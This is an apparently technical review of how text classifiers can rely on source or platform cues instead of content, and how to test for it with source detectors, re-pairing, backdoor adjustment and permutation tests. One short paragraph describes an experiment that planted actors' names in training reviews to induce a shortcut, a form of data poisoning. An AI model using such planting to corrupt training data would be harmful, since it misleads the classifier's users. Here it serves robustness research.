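Very few minority-source texts can rule out complete reliance on the source. A source-only baseline with an *e* of 0.02 would classify three such texts correctly only once in 125,000 attempts. Ruling out moderate reliance takes more texts. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent texts is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, dates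 the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and notes that the rule also works for subgroups.

By this rule, the 95% upper limit for *m* is 10% after 30 minority-source texts without a cross-group error, and 5% after 60. The limit on *r* is almost the same. However, a pure content reader with a *d* of 2% has a 45% chance of making at least one error in 30 texts, so the rule will often not apply. A researcher can then use an ordinary confidence interval, which for six errors in 300 texts runs from 0.9% to 4.3%. These figures assume independent texts, and thirty posts by the same user provide much less evidence than thirty by different users.

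One experiment suggests that a classifier trained on a crossed collection may still rely on the source. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) planted actors' names in reviews so that each name went with positive or negative sentiment. With the planted names in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every test review in which a name appeared with the opposite sentiment. When each name was planted in only 0.1% of the reviews, and 20% of those had the opposite sentiment, accuracy on the reviews that broke the pattern still dropped by 4%. Platform artefacts are usually far more common than these names were, so a classifier trained on a set with a *q* of 0.8 may well still rely partly on the source.

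### The anxiety posts

The anxiety posts give Ajayi and colleagues a better argument than the one they make. These posts belong to the mental health group but reportedly came from Facebook and Twitter. A classifier following the rule "Twitter means cyberbullying" would have put the ones from Twitter in the wrong group. MentalBERT got only nine of the 80 test posts wrong, so it can't have labelled more than nine as cyberbullying.

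If all 80 anxiety posts came from Twitter, a source-only baseline with an *e* of 0.02 would have labelled about 78 of them as cyberbullying. If half did, it would have mislabelled at least 39. A source-only rule fits the result only if roughly nine or fewer of the posts came from Twitter. The study does not give the split between the two platforms, but it describes the class as coming from both, so such a small Twitter share would be surprising. This is evidence against a pure platform rule, but it does not show in the two-by-two totals because the anxiety posts are such a small part of the group.

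The matrix is weaker evidence against partial reliance on the source. If all 80 posts came from Twitter and all nine errors were cross-group errors, the error rate would be 11%, with a 95% interval of 6% to 20%. MentalBERT could then have relied on the platform for nearly a fifth of posts. If only half the posts came from Twitter, the upper limit would be more than a third.

A classifier could also have got the anxiety posts right by learning to recognise the dataset they came from, without reading them for signs of anxiety. In Ajayi and colleagues' collection, no dataset supplies both anxiety posts and tweets about bullying. If "source" means dataset instead of platform, *q* is therefore 1 again, and a source-only baseline would put most of the anxiety posts in the right group.

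The class seems to have an unusual vocabulary. "Restless" is among its ten most characteristic words in the study, and the two models that used only weighted word counts had recalls of 0.88 and 0.89 on the class, about the same as MentalBERT. An undocumented dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, may show where the word comes from. Its preview has 99 short posts labelled "Anxiety", and just over half of them contain "restless" or a related word. Many read like machine translations. One starts "Why is this cave", which would make sense if the original was in Indonesian, where *gua* can mean "cave" or "I".

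The match in vocabulary suggests, but does not prove, that Ajayi and colleagues' anxiety posts have the same origin. If they do, "restless" partly reflects content, since restlessness is a symptom of anxiety, and partly reflects how someone translated the posts. A classifier that depended on the word might do much worse on anxiety posts by native English speakers. Kaai and Hossain (2023), in *Domain Generalization for Domain-Linked Classes*, describe this as a common problem, in which classifiers generalise extremely poorly on classes that appear in only one domain because nothing in the training data separates the class from its domain.

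Ruling out one shortcut does not rule out others. Scimeca and colleagues trained networks on photographs of faces in which age, gender and ethnicity varied together, and the networks classified new photographs of the same kind perfectly. But none of the three features was enough to explain that score, so the researchers suspected that the networks were also using an unlabelled cue.

### Many cross-group errors would not prove a shortcut

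A high cross-group error rate can mean that the groups have similar content (*d* is large). One tweet in Ajayi and colleagues' age cyberbullying class is by a parent whose daughter had been left out and bullied at school and then attacked by other girls. The tweet describes bullying but isn't an example of it, and someone who saw only the text could reasonably label it as stress. MentalBERT labelled it as age cyberbullying with a confidence of 1.000. A content reader might have made a cross-group error on it, whereas a classifier that recognised it as a tweet would have put it in the right group.

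A very low cross-group error rate can therefore be a warning sign when the groups overlap. If *q* is 1, *e* is 0.02 and *d* is 0.10, two cross-group errors in 100 texts are about 170 times as probable from the source-only baseline as from the content reader.

Researchers can estimate *d* by asking people to label texts without telling them the source. Ajayi and colleagues came close to this when they checked the labels of 300 posts. Their kappa values imply that one annotator disagreed with the dataset's labels on about 26% of the posts and the other on about 5%. They do not report how many of these disagreements were between the two groups, the figure needed for comparison with MentalBERT's 2.3% and 1.5%. Even that figure would be only a rough guide, because a model trained on the labels can learn patterns in the content that annotators miss, such as a convention that any mention of school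 bullies counts as age cyberbullying. The model's *d* may therefore be lower than a person's.

Looking at which texts cross between the groups is more useful. If a classifier relies on the source, its cross-group errors should be much more common among minority-source texts. If the cause is overlapping content, the errors should be about equally common in texts from both sources and involve posts that people also find ambiguous. Most of the 123 mental health posts that MentalBERT labelled as cyberbullying must have come from Reddit, because it misclassified only nine anxiety posts. The rule "Reddit means mental health" would have kept those posts in the right group unless the classifier misread the platform. Reading the posts would help show whether it did. Rude jokes would suggest overlapping content, while short posts on harmless subjects would suggest that MentalBERT mistook them for tweets.

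## How easily can the source be read from the text?

A classifier can take a source shortcut only if the text reveals its source. Researchers can estimate *e*, the rate at which a classifier misreads the source, by training a source detector, which predicts only the source of each text.

### How a source detector works

Researchers build and test a source detector like any other classifier, but with the sources as labels. They compare its accuracy with chance, which is 50% for two equally common sources and 20% for five. If one source supplies 90% of the texts, always naming that source is right 90% of the time, so testing on equal numbers of texts from each source is simplest.

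A source detector should also do no better than chance when all the data come from the same source. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, tested this by splitting one collection of photographs at random into three parts and training a network to tell the parts apart. With few enough training images, the network memorised them all, but it classified only a third of new images correctly, which is chance.

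The task of naming a sample's source comes from research on images. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) called it "Name That Dataset". Using 1,000 images from each of 12 datasets, the best detector identified the correct dataset 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Its confusion matrix showed which datasets resembled each other. The detector mostly confused datasets of whole scenes with other scene datasets, and datasets of single objects with other object datasets.

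That pattern suggests the detector relied partly on what the pictures showed. Torralba and Efros therefore tried to hold the subject constant by using only the cars, cropped from images in five datasets. A detector still identified the correct dataset 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the pictures of cars also differed between datasets, since one tended to show cars from the side and another had many racing cars.

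Liu and He found that a modern network could identify which of three web-scale image collections a picture came from with 84.7% accuracy, even though these datasets were much larger and more varied than earlier ones. Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. So a researcher who reads some texts and notices no source cues has little reason to think that a classifier would miss them too.

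### What survives rewriting

*Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) applied the method to text, using C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, three collections for training language models. All three start from the same public archive of web pages and go through similar filtering, yet a detector identified the right collection 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. On C4 and FineWeb alone, it was right about 87% of the time. Two machine learning researchers who tried the same task averaged 63%.

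Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, treated the language model that wrote a text as its source. They gave the same prompts to five chat models from 2024, including versions of ChatGPT and Claude, so the subject of the prompt couldn't reveal the model. Their detector identified the right model 97.1% of the time.

Both studies then altered the texts to see how much information about the source was left:

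| Texts given to the detector | C4 or FineWeb (chance 50%) | Five chat models (chance 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% | 97.1% |
| Reworded by another language model | 79.5–83.2% | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | – | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | – | 58.1% |
| Layout or special characters removed | 72.4% | 95.1% |
| Words without their order | 63.5% | 88.9% |
| Formatting marks only | – | 73.1% |

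Layout matters more for telling the web collections apart. When Mansour and Heckel told the rewriting model to avoid line breaks and lists unless they were needed, accuracy fell to 66.0%. The chat models differ more in word choice. For example, ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". But those phrases can't be the whole explanation, because the models were still easy to tell apart after their responses were translated into Chinese.

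Sun and colleagues conclude that the models' texts also differ in meaning. That is plausible, but a paraphrase or translation usually also keeps the order of the points, the amount of detail and much of the length. A summary loses most of these, and accuracy on summaries was much lower, though still nearly three times chance.

For each row, the researchers trained a new detector on the altered texts. The scores therefore show how much information about the source remained, but not which cues the original detector used. A detector trained on complete texts may rely mainly on layout even if another could identify the source without it.

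A low score can also mean that the detector is too weak. Mansour and Heckel trained a small network to tell GPT-4o's answers from DeepSeek-V3's answers to the same prompts, and it was wrong 48.7% of the time, almost the same as guessing. When they used a much larger model, the error rate fell to 30%. To show that a classifier could not have recognised the source, a researcher therefore needs a detector at least as capable as the classifier.

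### Moltbook and Reddit

A recent comparison suggests that detectors can also do well on social media posts, even though these are shorter and messier than web pages or chatbot answers. Moltbook, launched in January 2026, is a forum modelled on Reddit where the users are AI agents. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared 73,899 Moltbook posts and comments with 189,838 from Reddit. Both sets came from five communities with the same names on each platform, such as "philosophy", "trading" and "offmychest", so that the topics would be roughly the same.

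A detector was first given only general measurements of the language, such as word length, readability and the share of words expressing emotion. It identified the correct platform about 92% of the time. Some of these measurements differed greatly between platforms. For example, words like "I" and "my" made up 6.6% of the words in Reddit posts but only 1.8% in Moltbook posts.

A second detector, which used weighted word counts, was right 95.3% of the time. The researchers then masked words that named the platform or its users, such as "moltbook", "submolt" (a Moltbook community) and "agent". Accuracy fell by only 0.5 points, to 94.8%, because many weaker cues also indicated the source.

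Topic alone doesn't explain these results. When the researchers trained their best detector on four communities and tested it on the fifth, its accuracy was between 89% and 95%.

However, the detector may have recognised individual agents. The most active 1% of Moltbook's authors wrote 47.7% of its content, and a third of the agents posted in more than one of the five communities. Goyal and colleagues balanced their sample by community, but they don't report keeping each author's texts together when they split the data into training and test sets. In a separate experiment with 50 authors from each platform, a classifier identified the author of a text 89.6% of the time on Moltbook and 45.8% of the time on Reddit. Still, a few prolific agents can't account for all the differences in language, since most of them remained when the researchers limited how many texts each author could contribute.

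The comparison also confounds the platform with the kind of author. Moltbook's texts come from AI agents and Reddit's mostly from people, so the detector may have learned to tell machine writing from human writing, which would not help it tell Reddit from Twitter. Goyal and colleagues describe it as a detector for these two platforms, not for AI writing in general.

Older research also gives reasons to expect human communities to differ in style. Goyal and colleagues cite 2018 research by Chandrasekharan and colleagues, which found that some norms apply across Reddit and others are specific to one community. They also cite a 2018 study by Sharma and De Choudhury on linguistic accommodation in online mental health communities, where people adjust their writing to match those around them. If members of a forum come to write alike, their posts can reveal the forum even without naming it.

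### The word "filler"

The suicide dataset that Ajayi and colleagues used has an easily visible source cue. In one r/teenagers post, the writer asks for good Halloween movies and then repeats "filler" more than twenty times. In another, the writer asks whether the forum removes image posts and then adds "random text here" twice. These writers seem to have been padding their posts. A minimum post length would explain why, but the reason is not documented.

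"Filler" is ninth among the ten most characteristic words of the non-suicide class in Ajayi and colleagues' study. The other nine are common words, such as "people", "want" and "day". A fairly small number of posts padded with "filler" could have put it in the top ten, because the researchers ranked words by TF-IDF. This measure gives a word more weight in a post if the post repeats it and if few other posts contain it. In the usual version, each post's weights are also scaled to a fixed total size, so "filler" gets nearly the maximum weight in a post that consists mostly of that word, while an ordinary word in an ordinary post gets a small fraction of it.

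The word is a very reliable sign of the forum when it appears in this way, but it is of little use on its own. Suppose 2% of r/teenagers posts contained it and no r/SuicideWatch posts did. A detector that checked only for the word, and guessed r/SuicideWatch whenever it was missing, would correctly classify only 51% of posts from an equal mix of the two forums. To do well, a detector would have to combine the word with many other cues.

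Ajayi and colleagues' cleaning did not remove "filler", because it is an ordinary English word. A classifier that had learned to associate the word with the non-suicide class could miss a post that a suicidal teenager had padded with it.

The same data contain a less visible cue that is probably far more common. Each entry joins a post's title to its body. In the opening entries of a public copy, nearly all the r/SuicideWatch posts have no space at the join, as in "Sick of everythingI'm", while the r/teenagers posts have one. Someone probably processed the two forums' posts in slightly different ways. The people who wrote the posts can't have caused the difference, since Reddit displays the title and body separately.

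If the pattern holds throughout the dataset, a detector could identify most posts by looking for a missing space. Converting the text to lower case would hide the mid-word capital, but the words would still run together. Ajayi and colleagues' lists of characteristic words include "im" and "dont", which suggests that they deleted apostrophes without replacing them with spaces. "EverythingI'm" would then become "everythingim". BERT and its relatives split unfamiliar words into smaller pieces, so they could still detect strings like this.

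### What does the detector itself rely on?

A high score means that the texts differ between sources, but the difference could be in subject matter. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) examined the same three image collections as Liu and He. One of them, YFCC, comes entirely from the photo-sharing site Flickr and leans heavily towards outdoor scenes and people interacting. A detector could do fairly well on YFCC by recognising landscapes and social occasions. Similarly, a detector for r/SuicideWatch could do well by recognising suicidal language, and its score would then measure content as much as source cues.

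The difference could also be as trivial as picture size. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, noticed that the three image collections contain pictures of different sizes. A network receives every picture at the same size, but resizing leaves slight traces that depend on the original size. The researchers trained three networks to identify which collection a picture came from, then tested them on computer-generated textures with no recognisable content. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of the textures to DataComp when the originals were 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in that collection. When the originals were 640 × 640, the most common answer was CC, a collection where that size is more typical.

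Liu and He tried to rule out such traces by blurring the images, adding noise or lowering their resolution. Accuracy mostly stayed above 75%, and they concluded that the network was using more than low-level cues. Saleknia and Sabokrou argue that traces of resizing can survive these changes. When they shrank every image to 112 × 112 pixels and then enlarged it again, their networks' accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%. The shrinking also removed some real detail, so the lost traces may not explain the whole drop.

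To measure differences in content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou sorted the images into three groups by visual similarity, without using the collections' names. They used features from DINOv2, a network whose training makes it less sensitive to size and resolution. The groups matched the collections only 47% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They conclude that earlier work greatly overstated the differences in content.

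But this method probably understates the differences in content between the collections, because pictures can fall into groups such as animals, buildings and people even if one collection has more of each than another. A simple classifier trained on the same DINOv2 features, but with the collections' names, was right 67% of the time. Some of that improvement may come from leftover traces of resizing, so it is hard to tell how much comes from content. The textures are better evidence for the narrower claim that image size affects what these networks do.

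When Saleknia and Sabokrou added two more collections, the detectors were least accurate on DataComp and LAION. Both draw on the same web archive and went through similar filtering, so their content is probably similar, but so are their image sizes. Either similarity could cause the errors, so the detectors' own confusion matrices don't identify the cause.

### Present is not the same as used

Information about the source is present in a text if some detector can extract it. A classifier uses that information if changing it while keeping the content fixed would sometimes change the predicted label. A source detector tests only whether the information is present, so it helps to estimate *e* in the earlier formulas, but not *r*, the share of texts for which a classifier relies on the source.

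In one experiment, Liu and He took a network that had learned to fill in missing parts of pictures from ImageNet. It had not been trained to name datasets and had never seen the three collections in question. They froze the network and trained only a simple final layer to name the collection from the network's internal features. It was right 76.2% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a whole network of the same design trained for the task.

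The features therefore contained much information about the source, even though the network wasn't trained to identify it. A language model's features probably do too. If a researcher can recover the source from a suicide classifier's internal features, the classifier may have inherited this information from its general training, and its labels need not depend on it.

A researcher could directly test whether a classifier uses a cue as simple as "filler", for example by adding the word to posts from r/SuicideWatch and counting how many predictions change from "suicide" to "non-suicide". For Ajayi and colleagues' logistic regression on word counts, the researcher could just look up the word's weight, provided the word was among the 5,000 words and phrases the model used. Most source cues are much harder to isolate.

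Failure to detect the source is more informative than success. If a strong detector does no better than chance on two equally common sources, *e* is about 0.5, and a source-only baseline would put about half the texts in the wrong group. A classifier with few cross-group errors must then be using something other than the source. Scores like those for Moltbook and Reddit don't rule out the shortcut, and neither does the detector's 96.6% accuracy in identifying which dataset a safety prompt came from.

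Platform and subject are confounded in Ajayi and colleagues' collection, where the split between Reddit and Twitter posts is almost exactly the split between mental health and cyberbullying posts. A detector trained to tell the platforms apart would therefore probably do about as well as MentalBERT does at telling the subjects apart, and neither score would show whether the model had recognised the platform or the subject.

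A more useful detector would be trained on Reddit posts and tweets that cover the same subjects and were cleaned in the same way, then applied to Ajayi and colleagues' test posts. If it misidentified the platform of 10% of those posts, a source-only baseline with the same accuracy would make cross-group errors on about 10% of them, far more than MentalBERT's 2.2%. That would be evidence against a pure platform shortcut, although a detector trained on other subjects might miss cues specific to these posts. If the detector misidentified only 1%, the shortcut would remain possible.

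## What happens when labels and sources are deliberately re-paired?

A researcher who trains a classifier on one pairing of labels and sources can test it on the opposite pairing. If the mental health posts in training came from Reddit and the cyberbullying posts from Twitter, the test set would contain mental health tweets and bullying posts from Reddit. The platform and the content of each test post would indicate different groups. A source-only baseline that misidentified the platform of 2% of posts would put the other 98% in the wrong group. A classifier that used only content would make about as many cross-group errors as it did on the original pairing.

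Re-pairing requires a crossed collection. Ajayi and colleagues could not have done it with their data, which include no cyberbullying posts from Reddit. With crossed data, a researcher can create both pairings by choosing which texts to train and test on, without changing any labels.

### Swapping topics between authors

The clearest example of the method comes from authorship attribution, the task of working out which of several candidates wrote an anonymous text. Here the author is the label, and topic takes the place of source. If one journalist writes about politics and another about society, a classifier can tell their articles apart by topic without learning either writer's style.

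To measure how much this happens, Altakrori, Cheung and Fung (2021), in *The Topic Confusion Task*, collected 508 articles by 13 authors from the *Guardian*, a British newspaper. The articles cover four topics: politics, society, the UK and the world. Most authors had about ten articles on each topic, and the articles averaged about 1,050 words.

For each experiment, the researchers chose 12 authors and divided them into two groups of six. They trained the classifier on the first group's articles about one topic, such as politics, and the second group's articles about another, such as society. They then tested it on articles with the topics swapped between the groups. They used the two remaining topics to tune the classifier's settings and never gave it the topic labels. They repeated the experiment with 100 random arrangements of authors and topics.

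After the swap, a classifier that relied on topic would attribute a politics article by someone in the second group to someone in the first. Altakrori and colleagues therefore treat cross-group errors as a sign of reliance on topic, and same-group errors as a sign that the features do not capture writing style well enough. These are some of their results, and the last column follows from the two before it:

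| Features | Correct | Same-group errors | Cross-group errors | Cross-group share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylometric measurements | 63.1% | 15.7% | 21.2% | 57% |
| Part-of-speech sequences | 72.0% | 11.5% | 16.6% | 59% |
| Character sequences | 70.1% | 6.8% | 23.2% | 77% |
| Word sequences | 62.5% | 7.9% | 29.6% | 79% |
| Word sequences, rarer words masked | 76.8% | 7.9% | 15.3% | 66% |
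| Masked words, stylometric and part-of-speech features | 83.3% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 60% |
| BERT with only its final layer trained | 33.1% | 19.9% | 47.0% | 70% |
| A separate BERT model for each author | 51.6% | 8.2% | 40.2% | 83% |
| Guessing | 8.3% | 41.7% | 50.0% | 55% |

Stylometric measurements, such as word length and the frequency of particular characters, gave almost the same accuracy as word sequences but different kinds of errors. Word sequences led to half as many same-group errors but many more cross-group errors. This suggests that they carry more information about the author but also make the classifier more dependent on topic.

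However, a classifier that ignored topic would still make some cross-group errors. Each article has five wrong authors in its own group and six in the other, so errors spread evenly over the wrong authors would cross groups 55% of the time. For the stylometric classifier, 57% of errors crossed groups, so topic probably explains few of them, even though it made more cross-group errors than the classifier that used masked words. For the classifier that used word sequences, the share was 79%, well above what poor recognition of style would produce by itself.

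The researchers also ran a standard cross-topic test, which tests on new topics but does not give the two groups different topics in training. Word sequences reached 77.7% accuracy, 15 points higher than after the swap. Stylometric measurements reached 61.2%, about the same as after the swap. The swap is a harsher test of a classifier that relies on topic, because a swapped topic points to the wrong author, while a new topic only removes a helpful cue.

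The BERT results are harder to interpret because the swapped design leaves only about 120 training articles, few for a large neural network, and one of the two versions could adjust only its final layer. The results don't show that a fully fine-tuned model would rely on topic to the same extent.

Altakrori and colleagues created the correlation between author and topic themselves and trained new classifiers on it, so their experiment shows which features lead a classifier to take a shortcut when one is available. Ajayi and colleagues faced a slightly different question, which was whether an existing classifier had taken a shortcut. To answer that, a researcher would test the existing classifier, without retraining it, on re-paired texts.

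### Changing the correlation by degrees

A complete swap is the extreme case, but researchers can also weaken or reverse the correlation between label and source in steps. *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2018) extends a method the same researchers introduced in 2016. They use *Z* for the confounder, which can be the source or a characteristic of the writer, such as gender. A confounding shift is a change between training and testing in *P*(*Y* | *Z*), the probability of each label given *Z*.

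One of their tasks was to predict from 6,000 people's tweets whether they lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. They kept the overall shares of each city and each gender at one half and varied only how the two went together. At the extremes, 100 users would divide as follows:

| Users | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Men in New York | 45 | 5 |
| Men in Los Angeles | 5 | 45 |
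| Women in New York | 5 | 45 |
| Women in Los Angeles | 45 | 5 |

A classifier that recognised gender perfectly and used nothing else would label 90% of the training users correctly, but only 10% of the test users. Keeping the overall shares fixed matters because a change in how common each label is can affect the performance of even a classifier that ignores gender.

Their data also include a natural swap. The Liberals governed in the 36th Canadian Parliament while the Conservatives were in opposition, and by the 39th the parties had changed places. A classifier trained to identify a politician's party from speeches in the 36th could learn how members of a government talk, then mistake Conservatives for Liberals in the 39th.

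### Backdoor adjustment

Landeiro and Culotta tried to prevent these errors with backdoor adjustment, a technique they adapted from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal inference. The name refers to the indirect path between text and label that runs through their common cause, *Z*. The method requires the researcher to know *Z* for every training text, but not for the texts that the classifier will later label. With two hospitals as the sources, it works like this:

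1. Add two numbers to the list of word features for each training text. A text from the first hospital gets (*v*, 0), and one from the second gets (0, *v*).
2. Train a logistic regression to predict the label from the words and these two numbers together. This gives an estimate of *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*), the probability of label *y* for a text with words *x* from hospital *z*.
3. Calculate *P*(*z*), the share of training texts from each hospital.
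4. For a new text, calculate the label's probability as if the text came from the first hospital, then as if it came from the second, and average the two using the shares from step 3 as weights.

The formula for the last step is

*P*(*y* | *x*) = Σ*ᶻ* *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) *P*(*z*),

where the sum is over the sources.

Suppose 57% of the training texts came from the first hospital and 43% from the second. If the model gives a passage a 0.6 probability of documenting drug abuse with the source set to the first hospital, and 0.3 with it set to the second, the adjusted probability is 0.57 × 0.6 + 0.43 × 0.3, or about 0.47. The weights are the same for every passage, even if the wording makes the hospital obvious.

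Averaging would achieve little if the word features still reflected the hospital's usual rate of drug abuse. The two added numbers help prevent this during training because they predict the label's rate at each hospital directly, so the model can put less weight on words that only reveal the hospital. Increasing *v* strengthens the effect because training penalises large weights, and a feature with a value of 10 needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same influence as a feature with a value of 1.

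In the Twitter experiment, the weights of the words most associated with gender fell almost to zero, while words associated with the two cities kept most of their weight. When the correlation between gender and city changed greatly, adjustment with *v* set to 10 was about 20 points more accurate than ordinary logistic regression. When the correlation stayed the same, adjustment was at most about two points less accurate than the best method.

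A simpler method did about as well on these tweets. The researchers discarded training texts until every combination of city and gender was equally common, which removed the correlation. On film reviews, where the confounder was whether the film was horror, it was about ten points less accurate than the other methods. There were so few positive reviews of horror films that balancing the combinations meant discarding most of the data.

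The Canadian speeches show a limit of adjustment. If every Liberal in the training data belongs to the governing party, the model has no examples that would let it separate the language of Liberals from the language of government. The researchers therefore added members of the later parliament to the training data. With five added members, balancing by discarding did best, by 5 to 15 points, but with 58, adjustment did better.

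Adjustment also failed to help with Yelp reviews when the confounder was the reviewer's gender. It was slightly less accurate than ordinary logistic regression, and Landeiro and Culotta suggest that the reviews contained few signs of gender. A classifier trained to detect gender had an F1 of only 0.64. If the confounder is hard to predict from the text, there is little shortcut to remove, and the added features may only encourage overfitting.

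Adjustment also helps less when the confounder is recorded incorrectly. With accurate gender records, it raised the F1 on one version of the Twitter task from 0.78 to 0.82, but the gain shrank as the researchers deliberately added more errors to the records.

### Notes from two hospitals

Ding and colleagues applied the same idea to confounding by provenance, the hospital shortcut in their passages from the University of Washington (UW) and MIMIC-III. They sampled training sets in which half the UW passages and a fifth of the MIMIC-III passages documented drug abuse. The ratio of the MIMIC-III rate to the UW rate, called α, was therefore 0.4 in training, and they varied it from 0 to 10 in the test sets. This gave 1,287 combinations of α and the share of passages from each hospital, each repeated five times.

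They scored the models by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. When drug abuse became more common in the MIMIC-III test passages relative to the UW ones, the adjusted models did better. At the largest shifts, the advantage was 0.02 to 0.04 for models that used a list of the words present and 0.04 to 0.06 for those that used sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the text from a neural network. When the shift went the other way, the adjusted models did worse by 0.01 to 0.02.

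The researchers conclude that whether adjustment helps depends on the direction of the shift. This is true of the scores, but a lower score does not mean that adjustment malfunctioned. An α below 0.4 strengthens the original correlation, so wording typical of UW predicts the label even better, which benefits only models that use that wording. Only test sets that weaken or reverse the correlation can expose a source shortcut.

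The follow-up study *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) summarised this sensitivity as the slope of a line relating AUPRC to the logarithm of α. A slope of zero means that changing the pairing has no effect. For sentence embeddings of the clinical passages, adjustment reduced the slope from 0.035 to 0.005 in one setting. The adjustment made less difference for embeddings from Llama 2, a larger language model.

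### Fine-tuned models and newer methods

Those experiments kept the language model fixed and trained only a logistic regression on top. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, fine-tuned BERT itself. In training, the label was four times as common in one source as in the other, and in the main test they reversed the ratio. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group of texts a model handled worst:

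| Training method | Drug abuse, by hospital | Death in hospital, by admission route | Hate speech, by dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Balancing by repeating texts | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Balancing by discarding texts | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 |

Throughout training, ordinary fine-tuned models did worse on the reversed pairing than on the original one. Their scores on the original pairing were also poor predictors of their scores on the reversed one. Models that differed only in the random seed could score similarly on a standard test set but considerably differently after the reversal.

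None of the 15 more complex methods in the comparison had a higher average score than either form of balancing. Several of these methods penalise a network when the source can be predicted from its internal features. Balancing reduced the problem but did not solve it. Even the balanced models scored below 0.5 at predicting death in hospital, which is worse than random guessing.

Tan and colleagues left backdoor adjustment out of the main comparison because its designers did not intend it for networks fine-tuned as a whole. In a separate check, its worst-group accuracy on the drug-abuse passages was 0.52, against 0.83 for ordinary fine-tuning. On hate speech it did slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning, at 0.53 against 0.51. This comparison somewhat favors ordinary fine-tuning, because the researchers had tuned those models but used default settings for the adjustment. Still, the poor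 result on the drug-abuse passages makes sense, since the method depends on shrinking the weights of individual features, and a fine-tuned network can change the features themselves.

Another method tries to remove the confounder after training. Sheng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Interact*, kept the language model GPT-2 fixed and trained a soft prompt, a list of numbers that the model receives before each text, to predict the label. They then trained the prompt further to predict the confounder and subtracted the resulting change from the original prompt.

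The benefit depended on the direction of the original correlation. For hate speech, the method reached an AUPRC of 0.656 on the reversed pairing in one direction, compared with 0.453 for a simpler form of prompt subtraction. In the other direction, the scores were 0.532 and 0.497, and a third variant did better than both. Testing only one direction could therefore give a misleading impression of how well a method works.

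### One confusion matrix per source

A researcher who already has a trained classifier and a crossed test set doesn't have to build a swapped one. It is enough to make a separate confusion matrix for each source and compare the matching rows. Suppose a classifier for drug abuse gives these results on 400 passages from two hospitals (the numbers are invented):

| Hospital | True label | Predicted drug abuse | Predicted none | Total | Share predicted drug abuse |
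|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Drug abuse | 72 | 8 | 80 | 90% |
| A | None | 18 | 102 | 120 | 15% |
| B | Drug abuse | 28 | 12 | 40 | 70% |
| B | None | 8 | 152 | 160 | 5% |

The classifier's accuracy is similar at the two hospitals, 87% at A and 90% at B. But it predicts drug abuse more often for passages from hospital A, whether or not they document it, as one would expect if it had learned that drug abuse is more common there.

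The test has to compare passages with the same true label. Drug abuse appears in 40% of the passages from hospital A and 20% of those from hospital B, so even a perfect classifier would predict it twice as often at A. The test is therefore whether the prediction is independent of the source given the true label, written *f*(*X*) ⊥ *Z* | *Y*, where *f*(*X*) is the classifier's prediction for text *X*, *Z* is the source and *Y* is the true label.

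A permutation test shows whether chance could explain the difference:

1. Count the passages from hospital A that the classifier predicted to be drug abuse. There are 72 + 18, or 90.
2. Shuffle the hospital names among the 120 passages that document drug abuse, and separately among the 280 that do not. Leave the labels and predictions alone.
3. Count again, using the shuffled hospital names.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times and see how often the count is at least 90.

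If the hospital made no difference to the predictions, the real count would look like a typical shuffled one. The shuffled counts average about 78 and reach 90 only about once in 11,000 shuffles, so chance is a very poor explanation. If some patients have several passages, the researcher should keep each patient's passages together when shuffling. A large enough test set will reveal differences too small to matter, so the size of the gaps, here 20 and 10 points, is as important as the probability.

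The separate matrices also predict the effect of re-pairing. If the hospitals exchanged their rates of drug abuse and the classifier's error rates at each hospital stayed the same, its overall recall would fall from 83% to 77%, because more of the drug-abuse passages would come from hospital B. The share of other passages that it wrongly labelled as drug abuse would rise from 9% to 11%. If each row had been the same in both matrices, the exchange would have changed neither figure.

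In *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking*, Sheng, Ding and colleagues (2025) used part of this comparison with gender as the confounder. They measured how often a classifier wrongly predicted dementia from transcripts of healthy men and of healthy women. Because this rate covers only healthy people, it does not depend directly on how common dementia is in each group. They reduced the gap between men and women by zeroing the network weights most involved in recognising gender, with a small loss in dementia detection.

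The partial confounder test in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in predictive modelling* (2021) generalizes the shuffle. It first models how the confounder varies with the true label, then draws permutations that preserve this relationship. It can therefore handle continuous confounders, such as age, as well as categorical ones, such as hospital.

*Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018) does the opposite shuffle, exchanging labels among examples with the same value of the confounder and then training a new model on them. With the two hospitals, this would keep each hospital's rate of drug abuse but break the link between a passage's content and its label, so a model that still beat chance would have to be using the hospital to predict the label.

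Neither shuffle works in a fully confounded design, because swapping source names within a label, or labels within a source, leaves the data unchanged.

### Counterfactual invariance

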